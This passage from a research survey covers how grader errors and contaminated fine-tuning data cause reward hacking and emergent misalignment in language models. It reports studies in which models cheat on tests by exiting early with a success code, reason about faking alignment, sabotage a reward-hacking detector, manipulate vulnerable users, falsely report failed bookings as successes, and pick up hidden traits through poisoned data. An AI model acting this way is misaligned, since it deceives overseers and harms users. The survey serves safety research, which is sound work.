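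Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how often the model initially produced the trigger and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Triggers that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse if they were initially common, but usually faded before they could spread if they were rare. Triggers that tended to appear in right answers could spread even if they were initially rare, but they caused a plateau instead of a collapse.

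A grader with a lower error rate could even produce a less accurate model. In another version, the grader accepted answers close to the true value on either side. Accepting them on only one side reduced the number of wrongly accepted answers but also lowered the final accuracy, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Systematic false alarms were less dangerous. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The exception is a grader that rejects every answer on some topic, because the model gets no training signal on that topic and can't avoid rejection by answering differently.

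These triggers were artificial, but models find natural ones too. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that often approved answers that opened with a stock phrase. After training against it, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Not every natural flaw leads to this. Incomplete unit tests on one set of Python problems inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the wrongly rewarded answers did not become more common over 800 steps.

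Earlier training affects whether a model finds the flaw. In another experiment from the same survey, six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. Two of them, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

### From exploited rewards to misaligned behaviour

All of these experiments measured competence. Earlier work at OpenAI had produced emergent misalignment, but with a grader deliberately designed to reward inaccurate answers. The best evidence that an ordinary grader's flaws can shift a model's values comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025). "Reward hacking" means earning reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes instead of doing the task.

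Researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, for instance by training it on documents that described these methods. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick made the program exit with a success code before any test could fail, so the grader recorded a pass.

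The model learned to cheat, and its scores on tests of unrelated misaligned behaviour rose sharply at the same point in training. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned. When it worked as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. The training had not rewarded either behaviour. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in some agentic tasks.

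The setup favoured misalignment, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks worked. They did not vary how often the grader erred, so the experiment does not show how much error training can tolerate. An error rate measured before training would also have been misleadingly low, because the grader's flaw shows up only when the model tries a trick, which it rarely did at that stage.

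The number of wrong rewards did not determine the damage either. In two experiments, the same bad outputs did less harm to the model's wider behaviour when the prompt gave an innocent explanation for them. When training prompts told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but broad misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The insecure-code experiment had a similar result when users asked for the flawed code for educational purposes.

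## Fine-tuning on harmful examples labelled as acceptable

Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answers, so when a harmful answer passes vetting, nothing else in the data marks it as the worse choice.

### Imitation without a counterweight

Suppose a share $c$ of the vetted answers to some kind of request is harmful. If $p$ is the model's probability of answering such requests harmfully, and all harmful answers count as one option, the average training loss is

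$$L(p) = -c\log p - (1-c)\log(1-p)$$

The fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model's rate of harmful answers, $p$, equals the share of harmful examples in its data, $c$. Training with 10% contamination would therefore push a model that answers harmfully 1% of the time up towards 10%. DPO with 10% of its pairs reversed would push the same model away from harmful answers, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

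Harmful examples can also have a disproportionate effect on training. Each token in an example answer pushes the model by one minus the probability the model already gives it, so unlikely text has more influence. Suppose a well-behaved model gives benign tokens a probability of 0.9 and harmful ones 0.01. If 10% of the data is harmful, that part pushes slightly harder in total than the other 90% (0.099 against 0.090). The imbalance is smaller in practice because real harmful answers consist mostly of ordinary words, and it shrinks as the model learns.

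By this arithmetic, harmful answers to requests like those in the training data should rise in proportion to the share of mislabelled examples, with no threshold. The arithmetic does not cover unrelated requests, where a shift in values would appear.

### Mixing good and bad answers

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested for a shift in values by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. One series of sets mixed secure and insecure code, and the other mixed correct and subtly incorrect health advice. They asked each model 44 questions and counted the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

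Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. Wang and colleagues caution that 25% is not a lower bound, since deliberate data poisoning has changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

The gap between the two series may have little to do with code itself. Models trained on insecure code also showed less misalignment when all their data was bad, which the OpenAI team attributes to the way it generated the data. Those models tend to answer in code, which the grader does not count as misaligned. Ten of the 44 questions are about health, so part of the health result may be ordinary learning of the training topic.

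### What changed inside the model at 5%

The same team also used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes inside GPT-4o. This second network breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on activity from GPT-4o's middle layer as the model processed pretraining text, and obtained 2.1 million features.

To find the features behind emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened each feature in the original model to see whether its answers became misaligned, and weakened it in the misaligned models to see whether they recovered. Ten features had strong effects in both directions. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable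 characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role.

With only 5% bad data, the toxic persona became substantially more active in both the code and health advice mixtures, but the misalignment score was still 0%.

A threshold measured only from a model's behaviour may mark the point where a test starts to detect a change that began earlier. Small samples make this more likely. A model that gives one misaligned answer in 1,000 has a 45% chance of giving none in 800 answers.

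However, the team chose this feature because of what it does in heavily contaminated models, and a small rise in its activity may have no effect on what users see. The best evidence that a rise can matter comes from another of their models, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It scored 0% on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

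Changes in a model's weights also begin at low doses. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of benign answers and answers that complied with harmful requests. They compared the change in each model's weights with the changes produced by purely harmful and purely harmless training. As contamination rose from 0% to 100% across 19 levels, the change moved steadily closer to the one from purely harmful training, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 and no sign of a jump. This did not happen when the data kept the harmful requests but answered them with refusals. The study concerns compliance with harmful requests, so it does not show whether emergent misalignment builds up as smoothly.

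### Two readings of one experiment

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a larger version of the mixture experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. For finance, health and law, they tested obvious and subtle errors separately. Ouyang and Jin work for Invisible Technologies, a data company with a commercial interest in the view that small amounts of bad data are harmful.

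Their statements about safety contradict each other. They write in their conclusion that 10% incorrect data causes "a dramatic drop in both technical performance and safety", but in a figure caption they report noticeable moral effects only after 75%. Their detailed results support the caption. The table gives the "evil rate", the percentage of answers to general questions that an AI judge scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of evil.

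| Incorrect data | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25% or 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 46.5 | 0 |

The health figures in the paper are a copy of the finance figures, so they add no evidence.

The results don't show a dramatic loss of competence at 10% either. With 10% bad code in training, 3% of the model's coding answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o. With 10% obviously wrong financial advice, no answer was poor or dangerous, but the share rated "excellent" fell from 89% to 16%, and nearly all the rest were "good". Fine-tuning itself may have caused that drop. No model was fine-tuned only on correct answers, and the one labelled "100% correct" is the original GPT-4o. Raising the wrong advice from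 10% to 25% of the training data lowered the excellent share by only two more points.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Ouyang and colleagues set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model always give its most likely answer. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question harmfully will usually appear safe at this setting, while one with a 60% chance will appear certain to answer harmfully. A smooth rise in harmful tendencies could therefore look like a threshold around 50%. The test was also small, since the lowest rate above zero, 2.3%, matches one answer out of 44. So the results are compatible with the misalignment the OpenAI team found at 25%.

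### When test questions resemble the training data

A model also appears to tolerate more contamination when the test looks less like the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. On the standard open questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even with 90% insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the code examples. The rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with 20% insecure code, and 25.0% and 43.3% with 90%, so most of the effect in GPT-4o was present at 20%.

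A topic, as well as a format, can cue misaligned answers. In another experiment, 10% to 30% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time.

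This pattern helps explain why a little ordinary chat data seems so protective. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad examples from four fields, then repeated the training with 5% extra benign data from a general chat dataset. The addition lowered the share of bad examples only from 100% to about 95%.

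| Bad data | Misaligned answers to general questions, no benign data | With 5% added | Misaligned answers in the training field, no benign data | With 5% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 4.4% | 51.7% | 52.0% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 51.7% |

The models apparently learned to behave well in general conversation and badly in the training field. Each figure comes from one run, but the drop in misalignment on general questions occurs in all four fields. Kaczér and colleagues note that general chat data suppressed broad misalignment better than the OpenAI mixtures did, where the good examples came from the same field as the bad ones. The topic indicates how to behave when the training data combine chat with bad legal advice, but not when they combine good and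 bad health advice.

Adding clean data can make a hidden problem worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users. A model trained on the combined set answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

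They explain this with a simple regression model. In the lists for Michael, the task and the name always occur together, so either could account for the German. Training by default blames the task, because the task is much the larger feature and a smaller adjustment to it is enough. Clean lists show the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the name is

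$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the bad one. The constants $a$ and $c$ (not the contamination share here) measure how strongly training resists changing its response to the task and to the name. With illustrative values of $a$ = 50 and $c$ = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples on their own give an $L$ of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76.

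Clarke and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind for misalignment. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples and varied how many showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under an instruction that only passing the grader mattered. When all the examples showed this, 6.7% of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples did, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed at about 4%. These rates are the highest each run reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

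All of these cues were deliberate, but systematic labelling errors could create them by accident. The financial-advice labeller, for example, would leave harmful examples on one topic among clean examples on other topics. Random misses would not create such a cue. In the German experiment, removing the names eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested.

### Dishonesty and refusals at low doses

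The lowest reported thresholds come from tests of honesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical advice into about 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. They tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure, for example when acting for a company that wants to hide a product's defects. With 1% bad advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell 25% below the original model's, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell 8%.

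The Llama result needs careful interpretation because clean fine-tuning evidently made the model much more honest on this test. With 2% bad advice in the fine-tuning data, Llama's honesty was 10% below the original model's but about 40% below that of a version fine-tuned only on clean data. Since the score can shift so much without any bad data, a small drop is hard to attribute to contamination.

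Hu and colleagues also report thresholds for deception, where a model's reasoning is honest but its answer is not. They put the thresholds at 2% bad data for Qwen and about 30% for Llama, but their figures do not support such precise values.

| Bad advice | Qwen2.5-7B deception rate | Llama-3.1-8B deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.7% | 26.9% |
| 0% (clean fine-tuning) | 18.9% | 25.7% |
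| 2% | 22.8% | not reported |
| 5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| 30% | not reported | 30.6% |
| 50% | not reported | 26.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 180 questions. If so, Qwen's rise from 18.9% to 22.8% is seven more deceptive answers, which chance could easily produce. The steady climb to 26% is stronger evidence of an effect. Llama's rate goes up and down, and returns to its original level when half the advice is bad. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the same Shanghai laboratory, nonetheless concludes that 1–5% bad data is enough to cause substantial dishonesty, and that lower shares do less damage.

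Another experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to how label errors arise in practice. Llama-3.1-8B acted as a therapist for simulated users, who rated its replies, and the model then trained on the 10,000 best-rated conversations. Some users, such as a recovering alcoholic with an urge to binge, were biased and wanted approval for harmful plans. Their ratings acted as labels that missed harm. The deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% with 10%, 28.8% with 20%, 33.5% with 50% and 36.5% with 100%. It rose gradually and rather noisily, with no visible threshold.

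The way researchers elicit answers can also lower a threshold. *CANARY* (2026) amplified the effects of fine-tuning and first found harmful outputs, on 4 of 30 prompts, when 7.5% of the fine-tuning data was bad medical advice. It found none when the data instead contained a harmless legal persona or random tokens, even at 20%.

Small shares of harmful examples also weaken refusals, at least when the examples openly comply with harmful requests. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) trained Llama3-8B on 1,000 examples, mostly maths problems. The model's harmful score, where higher means less safe, was 2.2 with no harmful examples, 16.2 with 10%, 57.3 with 30% and 71.3 with 50%. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.5 with 5% harmful data, and raising the share to 30% added only four points. Any threshold for Qwen in that experiment must therefore lie below 5%.

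### Why the thresholds differ

The table brings these results together. "Dose" is the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data.

| Source | Model | Bad data | Measure | Result by dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (OpenAI) | GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | 44 questions | Misalignment appears at 25% |
| same | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 44 questions | Misalignment appears at 75% |
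| same | GPT-4o | Either | Toxic persona feature | Clear rise at 5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Wrong financial or legal advice | Evil rate | 0% at 50%; 0–9.5% at 75% |
| same | GPT-4o | Bad code | Evil rate | 0% up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code, mixed with chat | Standard questions | Below 0.4% up to 90% |
| same | GPT-4o | same | Questions with a coding cue | 22.3% at 20% |
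| Kaczér and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Bad legal advice, mixed with chat | General questions | 2.3% at 95%; 25.3% at 100% |
| Clarke and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Gaming of grading criteria | Questions with the training instruction | 15.7% at 20%; 6.7% at 100% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Bad medical advice | Honesty under pressure | 25% drop at 1% |
| same | Llama-3.1-8B | same | same | 8% drop at 1% |
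| *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* | Llama3-8B | Harmful compliance | Harmful score | 16.2 at 10%; 57.3 at 30% |
| *Safety Anchor* | Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | Harmful score | 66.5 at 5% |
| Bao and colleagues | Four models, 7–8B | Harmful compliance | Change in weights | Steady rise from 0% |

The choice of test probably matters most. For GPT-4o trained on insecure code, the apparent threshold ranges from 5% to above 90%, depending on whether researchers look at an internal feature, add a coding cue or ask plain questions. The scoring rule also matters. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the judge's cut-off between 50 and 90 and found that the measured rates of misalignment changed, although models still looked worse after fine-tuning than before. If the threshold were defined as the amount of harmful data at which misalignment passes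 5%, for example, it would change with the cut-off.

A benign control is needed here too, because Gupta and colleagues also got a misalignment rate of 4.5% from training on harmless scatological preferences. Kaczér and colleagues got a lower rate, 4.0%, from training entirely on insecure code, although their control, secure code, gave only 1.3%.

The kind of error matters too. Openly harmful answers teach compliance directly, whereas insecure code has to change the model's general character before it affects a conversation about boredom. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reformatted the prompts in the same datasets without altering their content and found that format alone can greatly affect how much misalignment results. This may be another reason why advice, which looks like ordinary conversation, has a lower threshold than code.

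Subtle errors are not consistently worse than obvious ones. In Ouyang and colleagues' results, subtle errors produced higher evil rates at 90% contamination but lower ones at 75%. The OpenAI team found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors in fully contaminated data, partly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which its grader excluded as incoherent.

Dataset size complicates any threshold stated as a percentage. Five percent is 300 examples in the OpenAI experiment but 50 in a dataset of 1,000. Clarke and colleagues found that about 500 bad examples among 100,000 clean ones were enough to teach Qwen the German habit, while the same share in a small dataset had no effect. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) reports that sycophancy jumped suddenly at around 250 poisoned examples and then levelled off. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number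 of Poison Samples* (2025) found that whether planted backdoors succeed depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents the model sees.

Other evidence suggests that the share of harmful examples matters more than their number. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), 16.6% of an image generator's outputs were unsafe when none of its training images were, 20.6% when 1.2% were and 25.5% when 5% were. Changing the share still had a large effect when the number of unsafe training images was fixed. Bao and colleagues found that the share of harmful examples explained 92–97% of the variation in their weight measure, while the number explained only 61–76%. But every model in their comparison trained for 100 steps of 16 examples, regardless of dataset size. At 20% contamination, a model therefore trained on harmful examples about 320 times, whether its dataset held 50 examples or 200. The experiment shows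 that the share matters more than the number of different harmful examples, but it cannot separate the effect of the share from that of the total number of times the model trains on harmful examples.

How likely a developer is to reach these doses depends on the labeller. The filter from the contamination example, which misses 10% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, leaves 1% contamination if 9% of the raw examples are harmful. For 25% contamination, about three-quarters of the raw examples would have to be harmful, and for 75%, nearly all of them. Qwen2.5-7B missed 83% of harmful answers as a judge, so with it, 28% harmful raw data would be enough for 25% contamination. With a competent labeller, most fine-tuning sets would have a few per cent contamination, a range where the standard questions detect almost nothing and the more sensitive tests give conflicting results.

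## Why the same error rate can have different effects

A dose such as 5% or 25% counts every harmful example equally. Several experiments kept the amount of bad data fixed but changed the examples or what surrounded them, and the resulting models behaved very differently.

### Some bad examples do more damage than others

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 bad answers to career questions. Its misalignment rate on 44 test questions rose from under 5% to about 45%. They then ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to the increase, and retrained the model on different parts of the ranking.

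| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Random 20% removed | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |
| Highest-ranked 5% only | up to 60% |
| Lowest-ranked 5% only | about 20% |

These datasets contain only bad advice, so contamination is 100% in each row. The last two rows use 295 examples each, yet one set produced about three times as much misalignment as the other. Two labellers who each let through 295 bad answers could therefore do very different amounts of harm. The gap might be smaller in a normal dataset, where the bad answers would be mixed with good ones.

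The ranking comes from influence scores, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. The standard formula is

$$\text{influence of example } m = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m$$

Here $\phi$ measures how misaligned the model's answers are, and $\nabla\phi$ is the direction of weight change that would raise it fastest. Training on example $m$ moves the weights along $-\nabla\ell_m$, the direction that lowers the loss on that example. The score is high when the two directions are roughly the same. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss rises in each direction, so movement in a direction where it rises sharply counts for less. This matrix is too large to compute exactly, so Paulo and colleagues used an approximation.

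It is hard to say what makes an example influential. One of the most influential answers told a customer service representative to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential sent an engineer with 14 years' experience, who wanted an advanced course, to a free one for beginners. Clearly wrong or overconfident answers tended to have higher influence scores, but the correlation was only moderate, and an example's length predicted almost nothing about its score. Part of the difference is that the model learns less from weak examples. After training on the least influential 20%, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the examples.

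An example's influence also depends on the model. Influence scores from different runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for a similar dataset of car advice, and some were negative for careers and education. A developer therefore can't find the most damaging examples just by reading the data.

Paulo and colleagues also compared influence scores with WildGuard, a safety classifier, on a dataset of half good and half bad advice. They used AUC to measure how well each separated the two halves. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998, so it misranked 2 pairs in 10,000. The influence scores had an AUC of 0.917, so they misranked about 8 pairs in 100.

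Yet removing the top fifth by influence left a slightly less misaligned model than removing WildGuard's top fifth, even though some of the removed advice was good. The influence scores were less accurate as labels but identified more damaging examples. They had an advantage, because they were based on a misaligned model's answers to the test questions, while WildGuard had no information about those questions. Computing the scores from only half of the questions worked about as well.

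### When clean data makes bad data worse

Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data, although developers usually expect the opposite. In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the model began answering Michael in German only after the team added clean number lists, which cut contamination from 100% to less than 5%. Extra training steps don't explain the change, because training for equally long on the bad lists alone produced no German. Using twenty times as many bad lists produced at most 4% German.

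They also fixed the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share of bad ones. The rate of answers in German peaked at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were bad. The model never answered in German when all the lists were clean or when all were bad, so a test of the bad data alone would have missed the effect.

A smaller experiment from the same team used incorrect labels. They added a white patch to one corner of images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. A small network trained on 500 of these, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, misclassified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When the team added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

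The regression model mentioned earlier explains why the right kind of clean data can do this. Let $t$ be the weight that the trained model puts on the task (continuing a list of numbers) and $s$ the weight that it puts on the name. Training minimises

$$n_p\,(1-t-s)^2 + (a+n_c)\,t^2 + c\,s^2$$

The first term covers the $n_p$ bad examples, in which the two weights should add up to 1. The second covers the $n_c$ clean examples, which push $t$ towards 0. As before, $a$ and $c$ measure training's resistance to changing each weight. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the earlier formula for $L$, which is the value of $s$ when the clean task matches the bad one exactly. With 5,000 bad lists and the illustrative constants from before ($a$ = 50, $c$ = 1,500), the weights are:

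| Clean lists | Weight on the task | Weight on the name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so only the last column affects the answer. Without clean lists, almost all of the trait is tied to the task, and a chat test cannot detect that part.

Dilution can still help if the clean data is different enough from the bad data. In the formula, unrelated clean data leaves the weight on the name at about 0.03, however much is added. The misalignment experiment, in which 20% of the examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria, fits this fairly well. The misalignment rate under the training instruction was 15.7% with closely matched clean data, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with school maths problems, compared with 6.7% for the bad data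 alone. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier study of hidden preferences in which replacing a quarter of the data with neutral examples nearly eliminated the effect.

The regression does not explain some results. Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 bad lists and no clean data, which should be impossible under the formula. Bad data alone was also enough in the original insecure-code experiment. Clean data is therefore not always necessary for bad data to have an effect, but it can reverse the expected relationship between contamination and harm. Dubiński and colleagues found that when prompts to GPT-4o contained a coding cue, misaligned answers to some questions became less common as the share of insecure code rose, although the average rate across all questions increased.

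### Errors confined to a few users

Random errors and concentrated errors can have the same average rate. Suppose 98% of a chatbot's users judge its answers perfectly, while the other 2% reward harmful answers and reject sensible ones. Missed harm and false alarms both average 2%, so the net signal (1 minus the two error rates) is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Within the small group, the net signal is −1 because every judgment is reversed.

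Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most of them rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in. Each conversation began with a description of the user, and the descriptions of those few implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

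Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the group got smaller. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test prompts did not resemble those users' messages.

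Safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful worked somewhat better, but it sometimes changed the problem instead of removing it. In a separate travel-booking task, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded when trained without the filter, and to talk users out of the trip when trained with it.

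The model could target users based on their descriptions. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens without such a cue. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to comfort simulated users. Depending on the training run, between 0% and 50% of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters at fault.

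The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, and training without any validation-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised the rate by three to four points. The rise was only slightly smaller for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) than for those who made no request (13 points).

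The model could still tell the two kinds of poster apart at least as well as before. It had lowered its cut-off for approval, as a classifier does when it learns from a lenient labeller, so it approved of innocent posters more often too.

When the training prompts stated what each user wanted and about a quarter of users sought validation, the model endorsed at least 96% of the posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed other at-fault posters less often than it had before training. When the same share of users sought validation but the prompts hid their goals, the model instead became slightly too lenient with everyone. If the hidden-goal trend continued in a straight line down to a 2% share, the model would become less than one point more lenient, a change that most tests would miss.

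Both studies used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues made the vulnerable ones unusually easy to identify. But real feedback also has patterns. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of commercial chatbots, reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often skip it when the chatbot asks a clarifying question. Some users may also mislead a model deliberately. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small amount of malicious feedback was enough to spread false information to all users.

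### Training data that no label would flag

Values can also shift when every label is correct. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chooses the cat.

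The instruction apparently makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose certain numbers, and the student picks up the teacher's preference while learning to reproduce them. The effect usually requires the two models to share an origin. Cloud's team found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

More worrying traits can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher cheated in every game against a chess program that it could not beat fairly. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists, which contained no names or French, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names.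 These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next tokens, which contain more information than the lists alone.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it mainly with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model that had acquired a preference for wolves named the wolf in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. However, Clarke and colleagues transmitted the German habit by training all of Gemma's weights, although it usually faded later in training. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to offer some protection, but it does not always prevent the effect.

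Ordinary facts can have a similar effect. Clarke and colleagues describe a December 2025 experiment in which Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. The same team also trained a model on 90 innocuous answers that matched details of Hitler's biography, and it adopted his persona. A labeller would have no reason to object to any single answer, because the problem exists only in the collection.

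In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, the training examples were good advice in their own setting. One dataset contained advice to choose breeding animals by sex, and another contained advice to keep and share research data. The researchers used a language model to remove the few examples that seemed misaligned, then fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

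After training on the breeding examples, the models gave misaligned answers to 29–51% of questions about gender equality among people, up from at most 3.4%. After training on the research examples, they gave misaligned answers to 12–31% of questions about personal privacy, up from at most 2.4%. On the eight questions from the insecure-code experiment, the rate never exceeded 2%. Adding four times as much general safety data did not reliably reduce misaligned answers about privacy. The researchers had written test questions to resemble the training examples, but rewording them only partly reduced the effect.

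### Whether the errors form a pattern

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of random and consistent errors. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so half of the solutions were wrong. In one version of the data the mistakes were random, and in another all the mistakes on a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

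The study then measured the probability the model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters trained on random errors scored 59.0%, so it had partly filtered them out. A model of the same size trained on the consistent false rule scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the two solutions were equally long, which shows no preference for the truth. When the models wrote solutions to new problems, the one trained on random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained on the false rule got 35.5%.

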